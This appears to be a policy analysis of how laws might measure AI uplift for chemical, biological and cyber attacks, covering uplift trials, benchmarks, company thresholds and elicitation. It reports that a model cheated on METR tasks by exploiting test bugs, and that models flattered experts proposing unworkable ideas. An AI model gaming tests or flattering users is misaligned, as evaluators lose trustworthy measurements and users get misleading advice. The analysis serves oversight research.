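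Experts who did not know which plans had involved the model scored each stage for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, among other things. Under the rule, uplift is "material" if at least one of these scores meets two conditions:

- the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, after a Bonferroni correction
- the increase is at least 10% of the score's full range

The score has to meet both conditions separately for generative uplift and revisionist uplift. For example, experts might estimate the chance of success on a scale from 0 to 100%. A rise from 12% to 20% is too small to count, however many people take part. A rise from 12% to 24% is large enough, but it might not be statistically significant in a small trial.

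Stating the rule in advance stops a company from deciding what matters after it has seen the results. But the threshold of 10% of the scale is an absolute difference, so it can miss large relative increases when success is rare. A model that raised the chance of success from 1% to 8% would make success eight times as likely, but this would not count as material uplift. The rule is also lenient because it requires both kinds of uplift. A model that helped people write a dangerous plan from nothing, but did not help them revise one, would pass.

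Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift in one of the four domains:

| Domain | Model-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological results show why California's phrase "expert-level assistance" differs from uplift. The experts rated the model's instruction about equally highly in both domains, but the plans improved enough to count as uplift only in the radiological one. Amazon added training and filters to address the radiological result, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they tested it again.

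Some details in the paper are inconsistent. The group sizes in its table add up to 531, not 527. In a note under that table, a 70% threshold applies to how reliably a plan would succeed, but in the text it applies to how many plans involved technical instruction from the model. The paper calls the study a randomised trial, but describes the assignment only as an attempt to balance the groups by experience with language models.

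More seriously, the rule requires both generative and revisionist uplift, but the written results for the radiological domain describe only generative uplift. Unless revisionist uplift there was also significant and large enough, the one positive finding does not meet the study's rule.

Some of any gain measured as revisionist uplift may have nothing to do with AI. The crossover group spent another four hours, on a second day, revising plans they had already written, and people usually improve a draft when they return to it. A fourth group that revised with only the internet would have separated the effect of the model from the effect of returning to the draft.

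### Why paper, screen and laboratory disagree

Language models write plans well. Graders reward completeness and clear steps, and a model's plan can have both even when a detail is wrong. Blind grading may not fully correct for this. In the Scale AI study, people with access to models gave longer answers that were much more likely to contain step-by-step lists. An expert grader could often guess which plans came from a model, and Amazon's reviewers removed only explicit signs of model use, such as a participant mentioning the model's advice.

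In a computer task with an answer key, participants only need a correct answer from the model. In a laboratory, they also have to carry out the advice, and an error on the first day may not show until the end of the week. Joe Torres, who led the Active Site trial with Luca Righetti, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants with models asked for their materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

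Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about tacit knowledge seems to explain the weak laboratory result, and some evidence supports it. Both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. At Los Alamos, an early version of the AI assistant kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their machines didn't have.

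But the results for individual tasks don't match her argument's prediction. Growing cells depends heavily on practical skill, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and the models helped more with it than with any other task. The models were least reliable for assembling DNA, which required correct genetic sequences and a list of suitable materials. That is largely a problem of written knowledge, and newer models may solve it before they can teach manual skills. Torres has said that later models seem less likely to produce plausible but wrong sequences.

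How participants used the models also affected the result. Forty per cent of Active Site's model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a cell culture might have got them useful advice. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have changed much. Hong and colleagues suspect that skill in asking questions matters more. All participants had four hours of training in that skill beforehand, much less practice than a determined attacker could get.

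A written trial is therefore better evidence for a clause about designing a weapon than for one about making one. Even Active Site's trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project.

### Measuring uplift in experts

Nearly all of this evidence concerns novices. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the Hindustan Times that people with an advanced degree in biology might have a better chance of benefiting from a model. The gains in OpenAI's 2024 trial were small but larger for experts than for students, which is consistent with this.

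Anthropic has tested this with newer models by having experts write protocols. According to the Hindustan Times, the company found that experts with doctorates who used its Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology than those with only the internet. All the protocols still contained errors that would have made the experiment fail. The models also tended to encourage experts who proposed unworkable ideas.

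Gupta and colleagues excluded experts from Amazon's study, arguing that experts can already plan an attack without a model. That may be true of a few specialists, but a trial would have to test whether it is true of other experts. A chemist who has never worked with pathogens, for example, is an expert in only one part of the problem. One argument for concentrating on novices is that there are far more of them, so even a small uplift would affect many people.

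Experts are harder to study because they differ so much. One may have three years of experience and another twenty, in different specialities. Both may succeed without help, so researchers have to look for gains in speed or quality. Suppose experts' times for a task have a standard deviation of 10 hours, and researchers want to detect a saving of 4 hours. If they compared one group working with AI to another working without it, they would need nearly 200 experts in total.

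Researchers would need far fewer participants if they compared each expert's performance on two similar tasks, one done with the model and one without. If experts who are fast on one task are usually fast on the other (a correlation of 0.8), about 20 people would be enough. Half would use the model first, to cancel out the effect of practice. It is hard to find two tasks that are equally difficult but different enough that doing one doesn't teach people how to do the other. Experts who use the model first will also carry anything they learn from it into the second task.

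### Results that arrive late

Active Site's last session was on 22 August 2025, and its paper appeared on 18 February 2026. According to the Hindustan Times, four new leading models with better biology skills came out in those six months. Models also changed during the experiments. Active Site added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, and Opus 4 came out halfway through the Scale AI study, where only 11% of participants used it. A published uplift figure may therefore describe a mixture of models, most of which people have since stopped using.

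*Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* argues that rigorous trials don't fit commercial release schedules. The account comes from inside the Active Site team and was published by GovAI and by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It proposes running trials separately from product launches, ideally every six months. The main obstacle is finding people who can organise such trials, more than the cost. The account also recommends piloting studies of experts now, because those designs will take longer to get right.

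No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. In May 2026, the Hindustan Times reported that Active Site planned to release results from a follow-up later in the year. Until those appear, the best laboratory evidence on novices comes from models more than a year old. The delay matters most under a rule that makes a model's release depend on the trial result, because a developer would have to hold back a finished model for months while the trial ran.

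Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting uplift instead. Researchers would take the models that people have already tested in trials and fit an equation that predicts the uplift from each model's benchmark scores:

predicted uplift = b₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + b₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + ...

The weights b₁, b₂ and so on would come from past trials. A developer could then put a new model's scores into the equation within days and reserve trials with people for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift was close to a limit. But researchers would need results from many models on the same task to estimate even two or three weights with any confidence. The published laboratory trials are few, most are small, and they do not share a task.

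## Benchmarks, thresholds and who bears the doubt

A laboratory trial can take longer than the gap between two model releases, so developers mostly rely on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored by computer. The developer compares the scores with a threshold in its own safety policy and decides what safeguards the model needs. A regulator enforcing a capability clause would probably start from the same scores.

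### Why developers use benchmarks

Epoch AI reviewed the safety documents of eight companies in June 2025. Benchmarks made up about 40% of the biological risk tests that Anthropic reported, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI knew of no published biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Its analysts valued benchmarks because they are the only kind of test that lets outsiders easily compare scores between companies and over time. Developers usually publish sample questions too, so a reader can see what the test covers.

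Anthropic also uses benchmarks to decide which models need a trial with people. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released that May, reports only automated tests of biological risk. The company ran no uplift trial and no expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw dangerous help out of a model. It reasoned that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview, an earlier model it had judged to be below its higher weapons threshold. It made a similar choice for Haiku 5.5, a small model, according to its published model summaries (Anthropic, 2026).

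*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, objects that this reasoning works only if the newer model is no better on any relevant ability. Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on two of the biological tests, and Anthropic gave reasons to discount both results. Those reasons may well be right, but they rest on judgements about which scores to believe, and testing was supposed to reduce the need for such judgements.

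### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is probably the most informative of the common biology benchmarks. The non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety wrote its 322 questions about problems that come up in virology laboratories, many of them with images. They tried to choose questions whose answers nobody could simply look up. In the usual version, each question offers several statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for picking all the true ones and no false ones.

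Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Language models have scored higher since at least 2024. Of the figures below, Anterola and colleagues compiled the approximate ones, and Anthropic reported the other three.

| Model | Release | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | about 30% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | about 35% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 41% |
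| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | about 52% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 47% |

The scoring rule exaggerates the gap between models and experts. Suppose every question had five statements and a test-taker judged each one separately. Someone who judged 74% of the statements correctly would get 0.74⁵, or about 22%, of the questions right. Someone who judged 89.5% correctly would get about 57% right. A score 2.6 times as high could therefore come from judging only 1.2 times as many statements correctly.

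With 322 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so small differences between models, such as the drop from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, may be due to chance.

### Low scores, high scores and saturation

Epoch AI's main conclusion about benchmarks was that low scores are reassuring, but high scores leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous. To guide a novice through virology experiments, a model would need to be able to troubleshoot them, among other things, so one that can't answer troubleshooting questions probably can't guide anyone. Even a model that can answer them might fail as a guide, because the novice also needs materials, equipment, practical skill and the sense to notice bad advice.

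Some invented figures show how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, meaning that it could really help a novice make a weapon. Suppose also that 90% of dangerous models score above the expert average, and so do 60% of harmless ones. Then:

chance of danger after a low score = (0.20 × 0.10) ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.40) ≈ 6%

chance of danger after a high score = (0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 27%

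A low score cuts the estimate by more than two thirds, while a high score barely raises it. If models improve until all of them pass, harmless or not, the test is saturated. Passing then leaves the estimate at 20%, and the developer could have predicted the result without running the test.

Most public biology benchmarks had reached this stage by June 2025. Epoch AI found that two of the three most common ones, WMDP and LAB-Bench (a broad set of questions about biology research), were largely saturated. It also doubted what some of the questions measured. In one part of LAB-Bench, a model has to spot errors that the test's designers inserted into published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

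Leading models still score below the maximum on VCT, but the test can no longer rule out danger in them because they all beat the experts. Anthropic treats the expert average as its mark of "notable capability", and every recent model in the table exceeds it. Anterola and colleagues would keep an expert-level score as a precondition for concern, but note that it "does no triggering work" now that models already meet it.

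A low score can mislead as well. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, which concerns how DNA suppliers screen orders, Opus 4.8 succeeded in seven cases out of ten and the generally stronger Mythos Preview in none. Anthropic thinks that Mythos Preview took a reasonable approach and that the marking program wrongly penalised it. The company doesn't use this test for threshold decisions, but a regulator who saw only the zero would have been falsely reassured. A tester who fails to draw out a model's full ability can also underestimate it.

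Developers respond to saturation by writing harder tests. Anthropic now works with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics to test how well models predict the behavior of unpublished RNA sequences and design better ones. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the upper end of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Opus 4.8 scored above their 90th percentile at prediction but below their 75th at design. Anthropic describes success on the task as necessary but insufficient for designing novel biological sequences, so a high score will be ambiguous too.

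Benchmarks were attractive because they avoided the labor of testing with people, but developers have returned to such testing for the most capable models. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic combined automated tests with several that human participants carried out. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, raises the issue of this dependence on human-intensive evaluations.

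### What outsiders can check

Epoch AI was more troubled by the tests that were not public. Companies left out scoring rubrics, the range of possible scores, the names of the people who did the red-teaming, and how hard the testers had tried. Disclosing some of these details could help an attacker, though disclosing the range of possible scores would not. A high result brings extra work and restrictions, which gives a company a reason to test lightly or report little. Outsiders had to take most of the results on trust. Companies rarely ran their models on each other's private tests, so nobody could say how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trials.

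McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in August 2025 with STREAM, a standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a particular threat, how people wrote and marked the questions, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model and a human comparison group scored, and how the results affected the final judgement. They can describe most of this without publishing dangerous questions.

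Better reporting would let a regulator find weak tests, but it wouldn't determine where to set the threshold. Anthropic discloses that it counts a score above 0.80 as notable on each of two long virology tasks, and that Opus 4.8 scored 0.77 on one and 0.89 on the other. Readers still have to decide whether a model that exceeds the threshold on only one task is dangerous.

Written tests cannot settle the dispute over tacit knowledge. They also cannot answer the objection that novices lack a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Epoch AI thought that people sometimes overstate the importance of hands-on skill and that many people already have access to suitable facilities. It concluded that the tests gave neither strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons nor good grounds for ruling it out.

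### The companies' thresholds

METR found capability thresholds in 9 of 12 published company safety policies, according to Anterola and colleagues. The table compares the chemical and biological levels of the three leading developers, mostly from wording that Anterola and colleagues reproduce.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model must do | Compared with | How the company has applied it |
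|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly help" them make or obtain, and use, weapons with catastrophic potential | Not stated | Treats its main models as having reached it since May 2025 |
| Anthropic CB-2 (wording of May 2026) | A well-resourced team | Replace a world-leading specialist in developing a novel weapon | Best AI models of 2023 | No released model judged to have reached it by October 2026 |
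| OpenAI High | Novices | Give "meaningful" help in creating a known threat | Tools of 2021 | Treated GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as having reached it |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do the whole technical job alone | Not stated | Reported tests on GPT-5.5 as ruling it out |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Give uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Not stated in the threshold | Judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below it in November 2025 |

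OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind word their lower levels similarly. Anterola and colleagues consider a common standard feasible in principle at these levels, since all three companies describe people of modest expertise or means making known weapons. They add that the convergence is "only textual." OpenAI and Anthropic describe what a model can help someone do, whereas Google DeepMind's level also depends on how much harm would follow. A model could therefore give real help and stay below Google DeepMind's level if few people were likely to attempt an attack.

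Above that, the companies differ. Google DeepMind publishes no second CBRN level. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that works without people, while Anthropic's CB-2 depends on a shortage of human specialists, and neither definition includes the other's condition. The two companies also use different comparison years, which matters because the best models of 2023 include GPT-4.

All these levels are far above SB 53's figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries, because the companies have pandemics and similar events in mind. Anterola and colleagues point out that a threshold set for mass-casualty attacks will therefore miss attacks the law already covers. A company can truthfully report that its model is below CB-2 without having assessed the risk the statute covers.

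For models at CB-1, Anthropic runs classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, and controls who may be exempt. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in that protection.

### How Anthropic reworded its higher level

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 was unusually frank about the company's own thresholds. Anterola and colleagues quote the main passages. The company wrote that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passes CB-1. It also wrote that, on a face-value reading of CB-2, Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help to people working towards novel weapons.

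Anthropic did not conclude that those models had crossed the threshold. It called this "a very literal reading", which did not match the risks its policy was about, and said it would probably revise the wording. The card recorded Opus 4.7 as below CB-2.

The revision came within weeks. The version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website shows that version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 26 May, changed the threshold for novel weapons. Two days later, the system card for Opus 4.8 set the old and new texts side by side. They differ in four ways:

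| | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What the model does | "Significantly" helps them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Replaces one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, from design to use |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
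| Baseline | None | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic called the change a clarification of what it had always meant. It believed that its earlier arguments for placing models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. The critique of the Opus 4.8 card instead describes the change as a revision that raises the threshold, so a model that falls short of the new one may still have reached the old one.

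The critique is right about the most important term. A model that let a team of experts finish in half the time would help them significantly without replacing anybody. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8 might save even experts substantial time, and that it was uncertain how much the model could speed up weapons work by people who already had the expertise. That uncertainty bears directly on whether the model crossed the threshold under the old wording, but matters much less under the new wording.

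But the new text is stricter in two other ways. It covers weapons on the scale of COVID-19, while the old text covered only far worse ones, and it assumes a richer team, which would need less help from the model to succeed. Whether the threshold rose overall therefore depends on the model. A model that replaced a rare specialist for a wealthy team, with consequences no worse than COVID-19, would be above the new threshold but below the old one. The models Anthropic described in April, which helped significantly but had notable weaknesses in open-ended scientific work, were above the old threshold but are below the new one.

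Anthropic reworded the policy in May, although some later accounts place the change in the Risk Report it published on 14 August 2026. By then, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had been in force since 8 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observed under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal" that the definitions had gone from simple statements to more detailed ones. In its October model summaries, Anthropic still uses both levels and explains several CB-2 decisions by how far a model could stand in for human experts.

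Anthropic has a reasonable case that it kept to its intentions. It publicly admitted the problem before changing the text, printed both versions for comparison, and describes its policy as a voluntary framework. But one organisation wrote the threshold, decided that the literal reading did not count, and then amended it, which is a problem for a capability clause. If a statute had contained the old words, a court would have started from them, and Anthropic's April statement would have been hard to explain.

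### Why a biological limit is hard to calculate

Anterola and colleagues looked for a way to replace such wording with a number. They start from their formula for expected harm (attempts × chance of success × harm per success) and break the chance of success for a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Each p is the chance of getting through one stage, given success at all the earlier ones. If each of the six stages has a chance of 0.5, the whole attempt succeeds 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, of the time. If a model makes one stage certain, for instance by doing all the planning, the chance of success rises to 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. This doubling would reach a twofold limit, but the increase is only 1.6 percentage points, well below a limit of 10 points.

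Because the chances of success at each stage are multiplied, the hardest stage limits the overall chance. If five stages had a chance of 0.9 and one had a chance of 0.01, the attempt would succeed about 0.6% of the time. Making the five easier stages certain would raise this only to 1%. Anterola and colleagues think that language models have helped most with the stages that depend on information, and least with those that depend on materials and practical skill. If they are right, a model could get top scores on every written test and change the real risk very little.

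They warn against taking too much comfort from this. Some stages have alternative routes, and an attacker needs only one to work. If a stage has two independent routes, each with a 0.5 chance of success, the chance of passing that stage is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. If two of the six stages are like this, the overall chance of success is 3.5%, more than twice what it would be with one route per stage. Laboratory automation and specialised biological design tools may also be weakening the physical barriers.

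For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues did propose a minimum standard, based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that no model had completed before 2026. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model completed the whole attack often enough for the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate to be above zero. With the statistical method they chose, one success in any number of runs is enough to meet this condition, so the rule is easy to check but doesn't provide the protection against a single lucky run that they claim for it.

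They found nothing comparable in biology. A usable indicator would have to be unsaturated, validated by independent groups and relevant to the whole chain of stages, and no existing test is all three. VCT covers only one stage. Anthropic's own trials with people come closest to covering the chain, but other groups can't replicate them.

The missing test may be easier to supply than a record of past attacks. Researchers can check a model of cybercrime against breach reports and insurance claims, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. All six values of p are therefore expert guesses about events that have not happened, and no later data will correct them unless such an attack occurs. Anterola and colleagues give no numbers for the frequency of attacks or the harm they would do. They conclude that the evidence is too thin to support a biological limit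 that anyone could apply today.

### The burden of proof

When evidence is this weak, the outcome of a case depends heavily on who has to prove what. Suppose a law forbids releasing a model that more than doubles a novice's chance of success at some task, and the only evidence is the pooled estimate from Active Site's laboratory trial, an uplift of 1.42 times with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes values below 1, which would mean the model doesn't help at all, and values above the limit of 2. At that level of confidence, the regulator can't prove a breach and the developer can't prove compliance, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses.

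A bigger trial would help only in some cases. If the estimate stayed at 1.42, increasing the number of participants from 153 to about 500 would narrow the interval enough to exclude an uplift of 2. If the true uplift were 1.9, excluding 2 would take many thousands of participants.

The standard of proof can matter as much as who carries the burden. If the uncertainty has roughly the usual bell shape on a logarithmic scale, the interval implies a chance of about 14% that the true uplift exceeds 2:

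| What the law requires | May the developer release the model? |
|---|---|
| Regulator proves a breach with 95% confidence | Yes |
| Regulator proves that a breach is more likely than not | Yes |
| Developer proves that compliance is more likely than not | Yes |
| Developer proves compliance with 90% confidence | No |

Shifting the burden does not change the outcome in the two middle rows, because 14% is well below half. The developer loses only when the law requires it to be nearly sure.

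Chemical laws have placed the burden of proof on regulators in some cases and on manufacturers in others. Under the American Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a substance posed an unreasonable risk. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the agency's asbestos ban, which had taken ten years to prepare. The European Union's REACH regulation of 2006 instead requires manufacturers to supply safety data before they may sell a chemical. Manufacturers can usually produce these data with established toxicity tests, but an AI developer asked for the same assurance under a capability clause would have no established test to run.

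### "Cannot rule out"

When AI companies have been unsure whether a model crossed one of their lower thresholds, they have treated it as if it did. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter set of safeguards that went with CB-1, because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its High threshold in biology, but treated the model as High anyway.

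There is a good argument for assuming a model is dangerous when tests can't rule it out. Wrongly assuming danger means refusing some legitimate researchers, which is less serious than the deaths that may result from wrongly assuming safety. The company also avoids waiting for a trial that might not settle the matter. Epoch AI criticized the tests but thought Anthropic was largely justified.

The objection is that nobody can rule out such a risk completely, so the written threshold no longer settles the matter and the company has to decide how much doubt is enough. Anthropic has used this discretion differently at its two levels. Doubt led it to treat the CB-1 threshold as crossed, but it treated Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as below the CB-2 threshold even though it described ruling that threshold out as "less clear" for both models.

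One of the measurements behind those decisions fell just below a warning level. Anterola and colleagues report that in a series of trials that scored written protocols, Opus 4 gave an uplift of 1.82 times and Opus 4.5 gave 1.97, against a warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, and with small groups nobody can tell 1.97 from 2 or be sure that the later decline was real.

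Anthropic could answer that the two levels call for different defaults. Safeguards against known weapons were ready and fairly cheap by 2025, and evidence that models could help a novice was accumulating. For novel weapons, its experts had found specific weaknesses in the models' scientific judgement, which is some evidence that they lacked the capability. The company has also taken precautions without declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. It released Opus 5.5 in September 2026 as a model below CB-2 but gave it broader safeguards than its other models in that range, including limits on some biology research that could be used for good or harm. This was sensible, but an outsider could not have predicted it from the policy's two levels.

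Precaution also reduces the incentive to keep measuring. Because Anthropic applies CB-1 protections to its leading models by default, it has focused on improving its CB-2 tests and left its CB-1 tests largely unchanged. This is a sensible use of the company's money, but a legislature that wanted to forbid a specific amount of help to novices would need the CB-1 measurements, which nobody now has much reason to improve.

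Companies would probably be less candid under a prohibition. At present, a developer that says "we cannot rule it out" has to add some filters and accept some annoyed customers. If the same statement made a release unlawful, the developer's lawyers would stop anyone from writing it, and its scientists would look for reasons to call the evidence reassuring. Legislators who copied the companies' thresholds into a ban could not count on the companies to apply them as cautiously as they do now.

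A clause could reduce the discretion by stating the acceptable level of doubt as a number. Anterola and colleagues outline a biological limit of this kind, for use once the evidence exists. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage, thousands of simulations would combine their estimates, and the limit would apply if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a figure such as 2. The uplift would also have to come from the practical and physical stages that hold attackers back. Active Site's estimate was not made for this purpose, but it would satisfy the first condition. Although its best single estimate is only 1.42, it puts the chance of exceeding 2 at 14%, above the 10% that the condition allows.

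## Elicitation: how hard the tester must try

A confidence interval accounts for chance, such as which volunteers took part or which questions were on the test, but not for a tester who ran the model badly. If the testing software keeps discarding the model's notes, repeating the test a thousand times will give a precise figure that is too low.

### Capability as a maximum

A score describes a model and a set-up together. The set-up includes the prompt, the tools, the computing budget, the number of attempts and any further training. It also includes the harness, the software that passes tasks to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. If a clause forbids what a model can do, the relevant figure is its best score:

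capability = the highest score the model reaches under any permitted set-up within the budget

In symbols, for a model M and a test T:

capability(M, T) = max score(M, T, s), over all set-ups s in S with cost(s) ≤ B

S is the set of permitted set-ups and B is the budget. Permitting more set-ups or a larger budget can raise the model's maximum score but never lower it, so a clause that limits the score doesn't settle what it forbids unless it defines S and B. Nobody can try every set-up, so the best score a tester finds is a lower bound on the model's capability. If a law forbids a score above 40%, one sound result of 45% proves a breach, but ten results of 30% don't rule one out, because an eleventh set-up might reach 45%.

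A set-up that uses more computing power can lower a model's score. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gives scores for Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b model with its step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised the model's score from 33.3% to 76.7% on a mathematics competition, but lowered it from 33.9% to 26.1% on GAIA, a test of practical research tasks. A tester who used the same setting for both tests would have underestimated the model on one of them.

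The laboratory also assessed 18 models for biological and chemical risks. It could not rule out that most of them belonged in its "yellow zone", where developers should strengthen safeguards and control deployment. It wanted more in-depth assessment before making further claims.

A score is a lower bound only if it is sound, and searching for the best set-up can inflate it. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on a 100-question exam, and the model's true success rate with each is 50%. If the results vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 59% by luck. Testers usually avoid this by choosing the set-up on some questions and reporting the score on others. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, suggests keeping 20 to 30% of the questions for the final score as a starting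 point.

Keeping back only some of the questions for the final score makes that score less precise. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, and this approach would leave 64 to 97 of them for the final score. For a score near 50%, the margin of error would then be 10 to 12 points, compared with 5.5 for the full test. The Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a tester with a very large exam could keep back a larger share.

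### How much the set-up can change a result

The clearest measurements from 2026 concern puzzles, software and computer security. They show how much the test set-up can change a model's score, but they are not evidence about any model's knowledge of weapons.

The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores for the same model. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

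| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 99.9% result also cost less than the 62.7% result ($18,817 compared with $26,098), so a larger budget would not have made up for the weaker harness. A tester with only the Standard harness would have seen the gains shrink with each increase in effort above medium, and might have concluded that the model was approaching its limit somewhere above 60%.

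ARC Prize reports both results because they measure different things. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. People easily confuse the two. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with an older model's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, even though only the older model had used the Standard harness.

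The older model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) tested it on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, meaning the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task disallowed, and the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
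|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Under a legal limit of 50 hours, the model would comply based on the first row and exceed the limit based on the third. The interval in the second row would be too wide to show whether it complied. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged the model's general level partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend.

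Counting cheating as success would be wrong in a test of weapons knowledge, because a model that finds the answer key hasn't shown that it knows any biology. But counting it as failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the same task honestly. A clause would need a scoring rule, and a tester would have to read the records of individual attempts to apply it.

### Computing budgets and repeated attempts

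The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how results change with the number of tokens a model may use on a task. One test is a simulated 32-step network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Anterola and colleagues based their proposed cyber standard on this attack. In AISI's results from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16. Models kept making progress as their budgets rose to 100 million tokens.

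According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the whole attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no complete attack. A developer could have stayed below the proposed standard by testing with too small a budget.

On a set of narrower security tasks, AISI estimated the leading models' time horizon, meaning the length of task they could complete 80% of the time. It was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so testing with a budget fixed by statute would understate each new generation's abilities by more. It would also make progress look slower, since the time horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget and every 40 to 50 days at the larger one, as The Decoder reported.

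AISI recommends publishing the whole curve of scores against budget, and it is working on a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more computing stops extending what a model can do. This would be a better rule for a regulator than a fixed number of tokens, but it would not be enough alone. The curve may level off in one harness when a better harness would produce a much higher score, as happened with Astra.

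It is uncertain how much of this carries over to biology. AISI found the largest gains where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. A model advising a novice in a laboratory can't check for days whether the cells survived, so extra tokens may help it less. They would probably help more with a long written plan, which the model can check for mistakes.

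A budget in tokens also differs from a budget in money because the price of tokens changes. Suppose a million tokens costs $10. A run of 50 million tokens then costs $500, which many people could afford but few would spend on one question. If the price falls to $1, the same run costs $50. A clause that allows testers $100 per task would cover 10 million tokens at the first price and 100 million at the second. The same model could therefore comply one year and breach the limit the next without any change to its weights.

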